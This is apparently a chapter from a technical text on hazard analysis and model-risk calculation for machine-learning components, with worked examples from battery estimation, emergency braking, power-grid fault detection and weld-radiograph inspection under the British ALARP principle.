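Some rights problems fit the established methods with a small change. Suppose the press fails to detect one hand in 10,000, which the provider considers acceptable, but 10 per cent of the workforce has darker skin that the training images underrepresent. If the miss rate is 0.5 in 10,000 for everyone else, it must be 5.5 in 10,000 for this group:

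0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 5.5 = 1.

These workers face eleven times the risk their colleagues do. The harm is still a crushed hand, so engineers can find the problem by testing each group separately and can set a limit for each, as they can for dusk and daylight.

Other rights are harder to fit. If the camera also records how often each worker reaches towards the press, and the employer uses the record in appraisals, the system intrudes on privacy by working correctly. A failure mode analysis would not include this intrusion, and multiplying probability by severity helps little when the probability is 1 and nobody agrees on a scale for severity. Acceptable residual risk is also hard to apply to rights. Society tolerates a small chance of injury from a useful machine, but a provider cannot defend discrimination against a few applicants on the grounds that it is rare.

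A HAZOP-style workshop could still find the privacy problem if its participants included someone who knows labour law and they asked what each recorded item might lead to. Deciding what is permissible would then be a legal judgement, which no risk matrix can replace. EASA's framework similarly separates its ethics-based assessment from its safety and security assessments. The mismatch is small for most machine guards, where the main danger is physical, but much larger for recruitment or credit scoring, to which Article 9 applies the same procedure.

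## Worked hazard analyses of learned components

Standards and laws require manufacturers to find the hazards of a learned component, but mostly leave the method to them. Since 2022, several teams have published example analyses of components such as a battery estimator, an emergency brake and a fault detector for power grids. All are demonstrations by researchers or companies, and none is the safety file of an approved product. They differ mainly in their starting point, which may be known sensor faults, the steps of training, the accident to prevent, or a list of neural network weaknesses.

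### Starting from sensor faults: an electric car's battery

No sensor directly measures the charge left in an electric car's battery. Conventional software estimates it by adding up the current that flows in and out, comparing the resting voltage with a table, and using physical models of the cells. In *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) analysed a neural network that estimates the charge from voltage, current and temperature. They consider underestimating the charge the most dangerous error, because charging may then continue after the battery is full. An overcharged battery can overheat, release gas into the passenger compartment and, in extreme cases, go into thermal runaway, in which the heating sustains itself.

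The analysis had four steps:

1. They divided the work between two standards. ISO 26262 covers the vehicle function and all conventional parts, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers the network. They left out ISO 21448 because the estimator uses no complex sensors such as cameras.
2. They placed a simple monitor without AI beside the network. It uses voltage and temperature to block estimates that could lead to thermal runaway.
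3. They treated the estimator as a sensor and took its failure modes from a table in ISO 26262. A sensor's signal can leave its valid range, be off by a constant amount, stick at a plausible value, or oscillate.
4. They assigned each countermeasure in that table to the monitor or to the network. Three tasks remained for the network's developers: detecting anomalies during operation, checking the output against known test patterns, and handling inputs outside the valid range.

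One row of the resulting table covers "sensor correlation", the comparison of sensors with one another. The test methods are a performance test and fault injection, and the assessor checks whether the comparison reveals constant errors and oscillation.

Fault injection means inserting artificial faults and observing the effect. Skoglund and colleagues scaled each input to between 0 and 1, stored it as a 64-bit number, and fixed one bit at 0 or 1 for an entire discharge. They compared the network's estimates with those from clean data, and repeated this for 62 bits of each of the three inputs. Faults in the voltage caused the largest errors, followed by current and then temperature. Bits stuck at 0 distorted the temperature data more than the other inputs, but those temperature faults changed the estimates least, so an engineer who looked only at the input data would have ranked the faults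 wrongly.

Some faults had no effect until the battery was partly empty. With bit 11 of the voltage stuck at 1, the estimates were wrong only below about 44 per cent charge. In this number format, the bit is already 1 when the scaled voltage is above 0.5, so the fault has no effect there. Between 0.25 and 0.5 the bit should be 0, and forcing it to 1 multiplies the value by four, so that 0.4 becomes 1.6. A test on a nearly full battery would have missed this fault. A range check would catch it, since 1.6 is outside the valid range, but would miss a bit stuck at 0, which makes the value smaller and leaves it in range.

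The experiment supports the case for a monitor, but Skoglund and colleagues did not test one. The monitor uses voltage, the input to which the network is most sensitive, so a fault in a shared voltage sensor could cause errors in both the monitor and the network. The two error measures do not distinguish underestimates, which are dangerous, from overestimates. The data covered only discharging, although overcharging happens while the car is plugged in. Skoglund and colleagues expect similar results for charging.

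A more basic limit is that the experiment tested broken inputs, which conventional functional safety already covers. It did not test for functional insufficiencies, such as a network that gives poor estimates for an old or very cold battery even when all the sensors work. Skoglund and colleagues say that an assessor must check whether the training data are representative and remain valid over time, but they did not do so for this network.

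### Starting from the training process: the ML FMEA

Factory engineers often apply failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to production steps, such as welding or painting, instead of to the parts of the product. *The ML FMEA* (Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by staff at the self-driving truck developer Torc, applies the same approach to developing a model. It divides the work into eleven steps, from requesting data through cleaning, training and deployment to analysing feedback from the field. Ordinary FMEA is difficult to apply to a network because the individual weights have no separate functions to analyse, and analysing the steps avoids this problem.

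A ready-made template lists failure modes, causes and good practice for each step. The team scores each failure mode for severity, likelihood of occurrence and difficulty of detection, usually from 1 to 10, and multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number. The table below shows one row of the template, with an illustrative application to the pedestrian detector in the right-hand column.

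| Column | Template | Pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| Step | Preprocess data | Clean the road images before training |
| Guide word | Missing | Some images have no distance reading |
| Failure mode | Insufficient data preprocessing | The cleaned set contains too few backlit people |
| Cause | Poor handling of missing values | A script deletes every image without a reading, and low sun often blinds the distance sensor |
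| Good practice | Standardise data cleaning | Keep these images and report all deletions by light condition |

The template's users assign the scores themselves. If the team gives this row a severity of 9, an occurrence of 5, and a detection score of 8 because nobody routinely looks at deleted images, the risk priority number is 9 × 5 × 8 = 360. With the new cleaning procedure, occurrence might fall to 2 and detection to 3, reducing the number to 9 × 2 × 3 = 54. Severity stays at 9 because the procedure does not change how badly a missed pedestrian would be hurt. The speakers in Torc's June 2025 public presentation, *The ML FMEA Virtual Event*, explained that severity scores come from the FMEA of the whole system.

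One speaker observed that teams often respond to a triggering condition by calling for more training data, when the cause may be a systematic mistake by the annotators. Working through a row like this step by step gives teams a reason to check the annotations first.

The template should be read critically because some of its remedies do not match their causes. For an unsuitable algorithm, it lists automatic tuning of the training settings, which cannot make the algorithm suitable. The speakers suggested better remedies, such as defining the problem more clearly and comparing several models. For delays in importing data, the template lists data quality checks, which do not make the data any newer. The priority number can also mislead, since a fatal but rare and easily detected failure with scores of 9, 2 and 2 gets 36, while a nuisance with scores of 3, 5 and 5 gets 75.

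The paper presents a concept and reports no application. At the time of the presentation, Torc had been trying the method on one of its own models for several months. The speakers stressed that the method does not replace a hazard analysis of the vehicle.

### Starting from the accident: an emergency brake and a rover

A team can also begin with the harm it wants to prevent and work back to the model. Two projects did this for machines that brake for pedestrians. Both started from the same two hazards: failing to brake when someone is in the way, and braking without cause.

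SMIRK is an emergency brake for country roads that exists only in a simulator. Its radar reports any object the car would hit within four seconds, and a neural network then checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A further check, which the developers call a safety cage, rejects images unlike the training data. If both checks are positive, the car brakes with full force. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, built SMIRK in a two-year project so that they could publish a complete safety case for its network, using AMLAS. They held a hazard workshop with all the participating organisations, which led to these ratings:

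| Hazard | Severity | Controllability |
|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrian | Very high, with a high risk of death | High, because the driver can still brake |
| Ghost braking | High, possibly fatal | Very low, because the driver cannot counteract it |

They then turned the two hazards into measurable requirements. The network may miss at most 7 per cent of pedestrians within 50 metres and report at most one false pedestrian per 1,000 images within 80 metres. In 99 per cent of sequences of five consecutive images, it must not miss a pedestrian in more than one image.

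The last requirement is stricter than the first. If the network misses 7 per cent of pedestrians and its misses are independent from image to image, the share of sequences with two or more misses is

1 − 0.93⁵ − 5 × 0.07 × 0.93⁴ ≈ 0.04,

which is four times the permitted 1 per cent. If it misses the same person in all five images, as might happen in low sun, the share is 7 per cent. Borg and colleagues largely adapted their requirements from earlier research on pedestrian crossings, so the figures rest on precedent and not on a tolerable number of collisions.

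The safety cage reduces ghost braking, but it may also reject a pedestrian who looks unusual, such as someone carrying a large umbrella. The developers have to balance these two hazards. Borg and colleagues report that the formula for choosing the best trained version sets this balance, so the whole team has to agree on it. They also warn that a simulator provides poor examples of things that are not pedestrians, which weakens any claim about ghost braking on real roads.

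Even for this narrow use, AMLAS required 34 documents and other pieces of evidence. Borg and colleagues claim that the evidence is sufficient for SMIRK in its simulated environment, but insist that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle. They excluded deliberate attacks because ISO 21448 does not cover them. The network produces no explanations for its outputs, so the safety case relies on requirements, reviews and tests.

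Siemens developed a method that traces such hazards back through the machine. A conventional fault tree normally covers broken parts. Zeller argues in *Combining functional safety and SOTIF Analysis using Component Fault and Deficiency Trees* that analyzing failures alone is not enough for a system with machine learning, so the method adds deficiencies to the tree. Each deficiency combines a functional insufficiency with the condition that triggers it. Every component has its own small tree, and the analyst connects these trees along the machine's signal paths. Different specialists can therefore work on different components and reuse the results.

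The worked case, which Zeller, in *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning*, presents, is a small rover with ultrasonic distance sensors and a camera whose neural network detects pedestrians. Software combines the two. The analysts took the rover's design from an existing engineering model, gave each component a tree, and followed the causes of a collision or an unintended stop from the brakes back to the sensors. A simplified branch for the collision, with illustrative events, would be:

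collision = brake broken OR [(camera broken OR backlit pedestrian) AND (ultrasonic sensor broken OR thick coat)].

"Backlit pedestrian" stands for the combination of a low sun and the network's weakness with faint outlines. "Thick coat" stands for the weak echo that soft material returns to an ultrasonic sensor. The analyst then lists the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of events that cause the collision. The five sets are the broken brake alone and four pairs, each made up of one camera event and one ultrasonic event. In one pair, a backlit pedestrian wears a thick coat and nothing on the rover is broken, so a tree limited to broken parts would omit it.

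The method cannot yet estimate how likely such a pair is, because Zeller knows of no established way to assign probabilities to deficiencies. Multiplying two separate estimates would be wrong in this example, since low sun and thick coats are both common on winter afternoons. Zeller suggests Bayesian networks, which can represent such dependence. He also doubts that the insufficiency and its trigger should always share one symbol. If the same low sun affected two cameras, separate symbols would let the analyst show one cause with two effects.

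### Starting from lists of known weaknesses

Engineers without accident records for a new technology can start a hazard analysis from its known weaknesses. Pavlitska and colleagues did this for the cameras of highly automated cars, using five weaknesses of neural networks from an existing taxonomy: poor generalisation, high computing demands, lack of explainability, implausible outputs and lack of robustness. For each weakness, they wrote down a hazard, rated its severity, exposure and controllability, and set a safety goal. They then repeated the analysis from an attacker's point of view.

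In the entry for implausible outputs, the hazard is that false obstacles trigger a wrong manoeuvre. Pavlitska and colleagues rate controllability as C2 because the driver can possibly regain control. The safety goal is to check that the network's outputs are physically plausible, which would rule out a pedestrian floating in mid-air, for example. In one of the attack entries, a sticker on a vehicle makes the network's output show an empty road. They rate the impact as high and the feasibility as medium, because the attacker has to get close to the vehicle.

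Priorities differed between the safety and security analyses. Implausible outputs had a relatively low safety impact but posed a greater security risk, because an attacker can exploit them. Problems with generalisation and robustness were serious in both. Lack of explainability fits the hazard table less well, since Pavlitska and colleagues describe it as not directly hazardous. In their table, its effect is to hide other failures from the engineers who test and debug the model.

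The assessment covers only cameras, and its ratings are the judgement of its three authors, who acknowledge that they used neither incident data nor a wider panel of experts. The ratings are a reasonable guide to what engineers should investigate first, but a different team could produce different ones.

*AI Hazard Management* (Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2023), a paper by Siemens researchers, provides a longer checklist of 24 "AI hazards", including incorrect labels, overfitting (too close a fit to the training examples) and data drift. Most of these are causes of hazards rather than hazards in the usual engineering sense. The checklist assigns each item to a stage of development, so a team can select the items for its current stage and then remove those that do not apply to its system. The team must give a written reason for each removal. For every remaining item, it sets an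 acceptance criterion, measures or judges the result, and reduces the risk if necessary.

Schnitzer and colleagues tried this on a neural network that detects certain ground faults in power grids. These faults can start wildfires and are hard to find because little current flows through them. The network only alerts a person, who decides what to do. For data drift, they reasoned that temperature and humidity differ between grids and can change over time, so a network trained on one grid may work badly on another. They proposed retraining the network for each new location and regularly comparing new data with the training data.

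The team removed discriminatory bias from the list because the data consisted only of voltages and currents. This may have been premature, because if most of the training data came from city grids, the network could miss more faults in the countryside and leave people there less well protected. The checklist's separate item for unrepresentative data should cover this problem, but only if the team keeps it.

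The trial consisted of four hours of interviews with the lead data scientist and domain expert. These covered four of the 24 items and produced no measurements. The trial shows that a small team can follow the procedure, but not that the procedure finds dangers the developers would have overlooked.

### Where the hazards came from

None of the six analyses took its hazards from accident records or operating data. They relied on expert judgement, on lists, or on both.

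| Analysis | Source of hazards or causes | What the engineers tested | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery estimator | Failure table in ISO 26262 | Effect of stuck bits in the inputs | The monitor, charging, ageing |
| ML FMEA | Template of known training failures | Nothing yet | An application to a real model |
| Rover | Experts working from a design model | Nothing, as the analysis was qualitative | Probabilities |
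| SMIRK | Expert workshop | Performance in a simulator | Real roads, deliberate attacks |
| Driving perception | Published list of five weaknesses | Nothing | Other sensors, incident data |
| Power grid detector | Checklist of 24 items | Nothing | 20 of the items, measured results |

The battery experiment came closest to producing a new finding from data. The experts had already listed stuck signals in the failure table, but only the experiment showed that the network was most sensitive to voltage and that one fault appeared only below 44 per cent charge. This division of work is sensible, because an experiment needs a category of failure to start from, and experts are poor at predicting how a particular network will react.

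No analysis could show that its list was complete. A finished checklist shows only that the team considered every item on it, and the lists differ. The Siemens checklist has no item for physically implausible outputs, which are one of the five weaknesses in the perception assessment, and those five do not include incorrect labels or data drift. Zeller says that his trees allow engineers to show that all risks have been mitigated, but this can apply only to causes that someone has put into the tree. He also considers it very challenging to identify the hazards of autonomous systems in an open environment. When a listener asked about dangers nobody has thought of, the Torc speakers answered that they do not claim their method covers all of them.

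Borg and colleagues used a technique that can at least estimate what reviewers have missed. Several people independently inspected SMIRK's requirements document, and the team compared their findings by capture-recapture, a method biologists use to estimate animal populations. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 problems, another finds 15, and 10 of these are the same. The estimated total is

20 × 15 / 10 = 30.

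Together the two have found 25 problems, so about five remain. A larger overlap between their findings suggests that fewer problems remain.

A team could apply the same calculation to a list of hazards drawn up by separate groups. The result would probably be too low, because the formula assumes that every hazard is equally easy to find and that the reviewers work independently. Experts with similar training tend to notice the same hazards and overlook the same ones. A low estimate is therefore weak evidence that the list is complete, though a high one is still a useful warning.

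### Operators and organisations

These analyses mostly treat the machine separately from the people who use it. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025) object in *The Missing Variable* that risk evaluation in general does this. In the standards and research they reviewed, they found no risk formula with an explicit term for how the AI, its operators and the organisation work together. They point out that even system-theoretic process analysis, which examines human controllers, identifies hazards but does not calculate risk.

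One example is a station that loads liquid hydrogen. If hydrogen escapes, an AI system predicts whether the gas will reach a flammable concentration within 200 seconds. A warning gives operators time to act before an automatic emergency shutdown. Engineers can add a monitor for the AI and a check on its input data. A conventional evaluation will normally count both as improvements, since fewer releases go undetected. But the additions also give operators more to understand, and the AI and its monitor may give conflicting outputs.

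Illustrative numbers show how an improvement of this kind can backfire. Suppose that the AI warns of 90 per cent of dangerous releases, that operators respond correctly to 90 per cent of warnings, and that the emergency shutdown fails once in 100 demands. For every 1,000 dangerous releases, the expected number of accidents is

1,000 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.9) × 0.01 = 1.9.

If the new equipment raises the share of releases with a warning to 98 per cent and the operators respond as before, the number falls to 1.2. If contradictory messages reduce correct responses to 75 per cent, it rises to about 2.7, which is worse than without the new equipment.

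Flehmig and colleagues propose modifying the usual risk formula with a variable for "socio-technical alignment", which ranges from just above 0 to 2. A value below 1 means that people, technology and organisation work well together and reduce the risk, and a value above 1 means the opposite. The value would depend on how transparent the AI is, how competent the operators are and how much they trust the AI, and how strong the organisation's safety culture and training are.

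The objection is stronger than the proposed remedy. In the hydrogen example, the ordinary calculation gives the right answer once the analyst enters a realistic figure for the operators' response. Flehmig and colleagues accept that the usual equation can include such influences indirectly, but argue that analysts are then likely to neglect them. This is a criticism of practice more than of the formula. An analyst who lowered the operators' success rate and also applied the new variable would count the same problem twice. If the variable is a simple multiplier, it can at most double the risk, whereas the radiologists in the earlier example tripled it by relying too much on their software. Flehmig and colleagues do not specify how to calculate the variable from its three parts, and they say their case study is not a formal validation.

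*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) compares AI with earlier technological disasters and concludes that safety assessments must cover social, organisational and cultural processes as well as technical measures. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), audits of how whole systems and organisations handle safety are still uncommon in AI.

The concern applies to SMIRK, whose workshop rated a missed pedestrian as highly controllable because the driver can still brake. A driver who has come to rely on the emergency brake may look at the road less often. The brake would then be part of the reason the rating is too favourable. Researchers could test this by observing drivers in a simulator with and without the brake, and use their reaction times to set the controllability rating.

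## A worked risk calculation for a weld-inspection classifier

Few published hazard analyses of learned components contain a probability, and none puts a price on the component's errors. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025) does both for a neural network that reads weld radiographs, which are X-ray images showing flaws that can start a fracture in a pipeline, bridge or pressure vessel. An inspector may need minutes for each image, while a network can classify it almost instantly. The question is when the network may replace the inspector. Three of the five authors are affiliated with HSE, the regulator that applies the ALARP test in Britain.

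The network sorts images into four classes: cracks, porosity (trapped gas bubbles), lack of penetration (weld metal that does not reach all the way through the joint) and no anomaly.

### The model risk formula and its inputs

Model risk is the expected harm from a model's wrong or misused outputs. The term comes from banking, where American and British regulators introduced specific rules on it after the 2008 financial crisis. For a classifier, the formula is

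R = Σₛ P(s) × Σₒ P(o | s) × C(o, s),

where *s* is the true state of the weld, *o* is the network's output, and *C* is the cost of the decision that follows from that output. A model whose outputs nobody uses has no model risk, so the analysis has to start from the decisions. Di Francesco and colleagues compare three schemes:

- In the manual scheme, an inspector examines every radiograph and never makes a mistake.
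- In the automated scheme, the company repairs whatever the network reports. If the repair crew finds a different anomaly, the company pays for both repairs.
- In the hybrid scheme, the inspector checks only the welds in which the network reports a crack or lack of penetration.

| Event | Cost |
|---|---|
| Inspector evaluates one radiograph | £350 |
| Repair of a crack | £1,000 |
| Repair of lack of penetration | £3,000 |
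| Repair of porosity | £500 |
| Failure from unrepaired lack of penetration | Full failure cost |
| Failure from an unrepaired crack | Half the failure cost |
| Failure from unrepaired porosity | A tenth of the failure cost |

The cost of a failure is uncertain. About three failures in four are minor, such as leaks, and cost around £50,000. The rest are major, such as ruptures, and cost £240,000 on average. The mean cost is therefore 0.75 × 50,000 + 0.25 × 240,000 = £97,500. The calculation doesn't include the probability that an unrepaired flaw leads to a failure, so it counts the full mean cost for every missed flaw.

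The probabilities come from a test on 246 images. The confusion matrix, which counts the network's outputs for each true state, contains these results:

| True state | Test images | Classified correctly | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No anomaly | 77 | 72 | 4 classified as porosity, 1 as a crack |
| Crack | 64 | 62 | 2 classified as no anomaly |
| Porosity | 45 | 37 | 7 classified as no anomaly, 1 as lack of penetration |
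| Lack of penetration | 60 | 60 | None |

### The cost of a cracked weld

The network missed two of 64 cracks, or 3.1 per cent. Because 64 images leave the true rate uncertain, Di Francesco and colleagues combine this result with a uniform prior, which treats all possible sets of error rates as equally likely before the test. This has the same effect on the expected miss rate as adding one imaginary image to each of the four outcomes, which raises it to (2 + 1) / (64 + 4) = 3/68, or 4.4 per cent.

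| Output for a cracked weld | Probability | Cost | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| No anomaly, so the crack stays | 3/68 | £48,750 | £2,151 |
| Crack | 63/68 | £1,000 | £926 |
| Porosity, so two repairs | 1/68 | £1,500 | £22 |
| Lack of penetration, so two repairs | 1/68 | £4,000 | £59 |
| Total | | | £3,158 |

Di Francesco and colleagues use random sampling to estimate that a cracked weld costs £3,156 when the network inspects it. Manual inspection costs £350 + £1,000 = £1,350, so the network more than doubles the cost of a cracked weld. Two-thirds of the £3,156 comes from the 4.4 per cent of cracks the network is expected to miss.

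Their published results for all four states, rounded to the nearest pound, are:

| True state | Manual | Automated | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| No anomaly | £350 | £93 | £44 |
| Crack | £1,350 | £3,156 | £3,441 |
| Porosity | £850 | £2,424 | £2,283 |
| Lack of penetration | £3,350 | £4,502 | £4,825 |

The porosity row does not match the confusion matrix, which gives costs of about £2,153 for the automated scheme and £2,032 for the hybrid. The published costs would be correct if the network had classified 30 porous welds correctly instead of 37, so one of the two tables probably contains an error. The discrepancy does not change which scheme is cheapest for any state.

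### A failure cost that comes only from the prior

The network recognised lack of penetration in all 60 test images, but its expected miss rate is (0 + 1) / (60 + 4) = 1/64. The rate is above zero only because the prior adds one imaginary image to the "no anomaly" outcome. Multiplying it by £97,500 gives an expected failure cost of about £1,523 per weld.

A weaker prior adds a smaller fraction of an image to each outcome:

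| Images added per outcome | Expected miss rate | Expected failure cost | Total automated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/64 | £1,523 | £4,500 |
| 0.5 | 1/124 | £786 | £3,774 |
| 0.1 | 1/604 | £161 | £3,159 |

Manual inspection of such a weld costs £3,350, so automated inspection replaces it as the cheapest scheme when the prior adds less than about 0.22 of an image. The choice of prior matters much less for cracks. Even at the raw miss rate of two in 64, automated inspection costs about £2,500, well above the £1,350 for manual inspection.

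The uniform prior is defensible here because 60 correct answers are weak evidence. By the usual 95 per cent rule, they are compatible with a miss rate of up to about 5 per cent, which would mean an expected failure cost of almost £4,900 per weld. But an engineer who reports only one prior hides how much the recommendation depends on that choice. More test images would reduce this dependence. With 600 correct answers out of 600, the uniform prior would give an expected failure cost of £161, the same as the weakest prior in the table.

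### Why the hybrid scheme wins when most welds are sound

Manual inspection is cheapest for every kind of flaw, and the hybrid scheme is cheapest for sound welds. Nobody knows a weld's state in advance, so the choice depends on the proportion of welds that are sound. The test set can't be used to estimate this proportion. Only 77 of its 246 images show no anomaly, and *Advancing Welding Defect Detection in Maritime Operations via Adapt-WeldNet* (2025) reports a similar proportion, about a quarter, for training images from the same collection.

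The hybrid scheme saves about £306 on each sound weld. If the three kinds of flaw are equally common, it costs an average of £1,666 more than manual inspection on each flawed weld, so one flawed weld cancels the saving on more than five sound ones. The two schemes cost the same when the share of sound welds, *q*, satisfies

306 × q = 1,666 × (1 − q), which gives q ≈ 0.845.

Above 84.5 per cent, the hybrid scheme is cheaper than manual inspection. It is also cheaper than full automation in that range, because the inspector prevents unnecessary repairs when the network wrongly reports a crack or lack of penetration. If all flaws are cracks, the threshold rises to 87.2 per cent.

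The inspector in this scheme sees only welds that the network has flagged, so the inspector can correct false alarms but cannot catch cracks the network missed. The hybrid scheme therefore misses as many flaws as full automation. Its advantage is financial. To miss fewer flaws, a company would also have to send the inspector some of the "no anomaly" images.

### How much further testing is worth

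Further tests are worth paying for only if their results could change the choice of scheme. The value of information measures this as the difference between two expected costs:

value of information = (lowest expected cost now) − (expected lowest cost after the test).

In the first term, the company chooses a scheme under its present uncertainty, and in the second, it chooses after seeing the test result. Di Francesco and colleagues calculate the value of perfect information, which assumes that testing would reveal the network's exact error rates. No real test can do this, so this value is an upper limit on what a test is worth. *On robust risk-based active-learning algorithms for enhanced decision support* (2022) applies the same rule to structures, where engineers would inspect only if perfect information is worth more than the cost of inspection.

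For lack of penetration, automation becomes cheaper than manual inspection if the true miss rate is below about 0.35 per cent. Under the uniform prior, the probability of this is about 0.196, and the average saving would then be about £169 per weld. Perfect information is therefore worth 0.196 × £169, or about £33 per weld and £3,300 for 100 welds. Di Francesco and colleagues give a higher limit of £5,107 for 100 welds. Their figure fits a calculation in which the company also learns how much each failure will cost, which it cannot learn by testing the network.

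Further testing on sound welds has no value because, although the network's error rates there are also uncertain, no plausible result would make another scheme cheaper. Uncertainty alone is therefore a poor guide to where to test most.

The limit for each kind of flaw assumes that the company can choose a scheme separately for each true state, but a real project has to choose before it knows which welds are flawed. Its testing budget should be based on the whole mix of welds. *System Effects in Identifying Risk-Optimal Data Requirements for Digital Twins of Structures* (2023), earlier work by Di Francesco, mentions the related danger that engineers may fail to collect data that are useful only in combination with other measurements.

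### The perfect inspector

Di Francesco and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect inspector is unrealistic, but consider one the most challenging benchmark for the network. Palma-Ramírez, Ross-Veitía and colleagues (2024), in *Deep convolutional neural network for weld defect classification in radiographic images*, give fatigue and subjective judgement as reasons why manual inspection is unreliable. A crack missed by an inspector has the same expected failure cost as one missed by the network, so each percentage point of missed cracks adds about £478 to the cost of the manual scheme. For a cracked weld, the manual and automated schemes cost the same if the inspector misses 3.8 per cent of cracks.

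The assumption does not favour manual inspection over the hybrid scheme in the same way, because the hybrid also relies on the inspector. With a human miss rate of 3.8 per cent, a cracked weld costs about £3,160 under either of the other schemes but about £5,150 under the hybrid, where the network and then the inspector can each miss the crack. This calculation assumes that the inspector is equally likely to miss any crack. If the network and the inspector tend to miss the same faint cracks, the inspector will miss fewer of those the network passes on, and the hybrid's disadvantage will shrink.

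The inspector may also behave differently after seeing a network's answer. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) notes that people may give an AI's recommendation too much or too little weight. An inspector who has seen many false alarms might dismiss a real crack.

Manual inspection can fail in ways that an error rate does not describe. HSE's *Radiograph duplication and falsification* reports investigations that found companies had not tested welds properly or had misrepresented the results. During the construction of a large steam boiler, an inspector noticed duplicate films, and further investigation uncovered large-scale falsification. A network that judges each image separately would probably have classified the copies like any other radiographs.

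### Test images and real radiographs

The calculation assumes that the network will make errors on site at the same rates as in the test. The images come from RIAWELC, a collection of 24,407 weld images that Perri, Spagnolo and colleagues, in *Welding defects classification through a Convolutional Neural Network*, introduced together with a network that reached 99.5 per cent accuracy on it. Other networks trained on this collection did much worse on radiographs from elsewhere:

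- Palma-Ramírez and colleagues report an accuracy of 98.75 per cent on RIAWELC, 90.3 per cent on 100 images from a public collection called GDXray, and 75.8 per cent on 600 images from the archive of a Cuban inspection company, many of them noisy or unevenly lit.
- *WeldVGG* (2025) reports a score of 99.9 per cent on RIAWELC and about 64 per cent on 120 GDXray images. The score, macro-F1, combines missed flaws and false alarms. After retraining on ten labelled GDXray images per class, it rose to 83.4 per cent.

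The two GDXray results differ widely, probably in part because each team cut out and labelled its own small set of images, but both show a drop that a test on RIAWELC alone could not predict. If the network missed 20 per cent of cracks on site instead of 4.4 per cent, and its false alarms stayed the same, the hybrid scheme would break even with manual inspection only when about 97 per cent of welds were sound. The uniform prior allows only for the small number of test images, so it does not protect against a difference between the test and the site.

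The error rates and costs may also use different units. RIAWELC consists of small crops from larger radiographs, whereas the £350 in the cost table pays an inspector to evaluate a whole radiograph. *WeldVGG* cut the GDXray radiographs into segments one centimetre wide, so a ten-centimetre weld would yield ten images, each of which could cause a false alarm. At £44 per image, the hybrid scheme could cost up to £440 for a sound weld, more than the £350 inspection. A company would need error rates per radiograph to use the published thresholds.

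### Lowest expected cost and gross disproportion

Di Francesco and colleagues regard model risk as ALARP once further verification would cost more than the risk reduction is worth. This ordinary cost-benefit test is less strict than the legal test of gross disproportion. HSE expects companies to choose the option with the lowest remaining risk that passes the legal test, and says the law prevents it from accepting a less protective option merely because that option is much cheaper.

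The disproportion factor is the ratio of cost to benefit at which the disproportion becomes gross. HSE has no formula for it, but its nuclear inspectors have used rules of thumb: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. In an example from HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist*, a chemical plant has a one in 100,000 chance per year of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340. Eliminating this risk over 25 years is worth £9,283, so with a factor of 10 the company might have to spend about £93,000.

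The same test gives a different answer for the welds. Suppose a project has 900 sound welds and 100 cracked ones, and the inspector misses no cracks. Manual inspection and repairs cost £450,000. Under the hybrid scheme, inspection and repairs cost about £168,000, but about four cracks remain, with an expected failure cost of £215,000. The hybrid scheme minimises expected cost, at a total of £383,000. However, manual inspection costs £282,000 more and averts £215,000 of expected failures, a ratio of only 1.3. That is not a gross disproportion under any of the rules of thumb, so the company would have to keep the inspector.

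For any share of sound welds *q*, the ratio is

(306 × q + 57 × (1 − q)) / (2,151 × (1 − q)),

where £306 and £57 are the extra costs of manual inspection for a sound and a cracked weld, and £2,151 is the failure cost it averts per cracked weld. The company could justify the hybrid scheme only above these shares:

| Disproportion factor | Minimum share of sound welds |
|---|---|
| 1 (lowest expected cost) | 87.2% |
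| 2 | 93.3% |
| 3 | 95.4% |
| 10 | 98.6% |

These figures treat the whole £97,500 failure cost as harm to people. According to HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, only risks to people count, so any business losses in that cost should be subtracted from the benefit, which would lower the thresholds. But the failure cost also makes almost no allowance for a death. HSE's checklist values preventing one at £1,336,800 in 2003 prices, and under the cost distribution that Di Francesco and colleagues chose, a rupture has about a one in a billion chance of costing that much. If every rupture killed one person, the mean failure cost would rise to about £432,000, and the hybrid scheme would not even minimise expected cost unless 97 per cent of welds were sound.

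A favourable ratio would also not be enough, because HSE does not accept a cost-benefit analysis as the sole argument that a risk is ALARP. Nor may a company use one to abandon recognised good practice unless the replacement is clearly at least as effective. If an inspector's reading counts as good practice for a given weld, the company would have to show that the network and inspector together miss no more flaws than the inspector alone. The paper recommends the hybrid scheme for mostly sound welds, but the scheme cannot meet that condition if the inspector is perfect, as the paper assumes.

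The legal basis for gross disproportion is open to some dispute. SHP's *legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk* points out that the 1949 *Edwards* judgment concerned a civil claim for personal injury and predates the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974. HSE agrees that the courts have given little guidance and have the final word. Until the courts decide otherwise, a company that bases its decision only on the lowest expected cost risks having its regulator reject that decision.

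### What the explanation tools added

Di Francesco and colleagues also apply two explanation tools to the network. The first is a saliency map, an attribution method that scores each pixel by

Sᵢⱼ = |∂S_c(z) / ∂zᵢⱼ|,

where *z* is the image, *zᵢⱼ* is the brightness of one pixel and *S_c(z)* is the network's score for class *c*. A pixel gets a high value if a slight change in its brightness would change the score a great deal. For one radiograph that the network had correctly classified as lack of penetration, the map highlighted the dark horizontal line where weld metal was missing. Grad-CAM, a related method that takes its gradients from a late layer of the network to reduce noise, highlighted the same line.

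The second tool searches for a counterfactual explanation. It starts with the image and changes it in small steps:

zₖ₊₁ = zₖ − η × ∂L(m(zₖ), y_cf) / ∂zₖ.

Here *m(zₖ)* is the network's output for the current image, *y_cf* is the output the engineer wants, *L* measures the distance between them, and *η* sets the size of each step. The steps resemble training steps, except that the search adjusts the pixels instead of the weights. To change the same radiograph's classification to "no anomaly", the search changed pixels in the region of the dark line.

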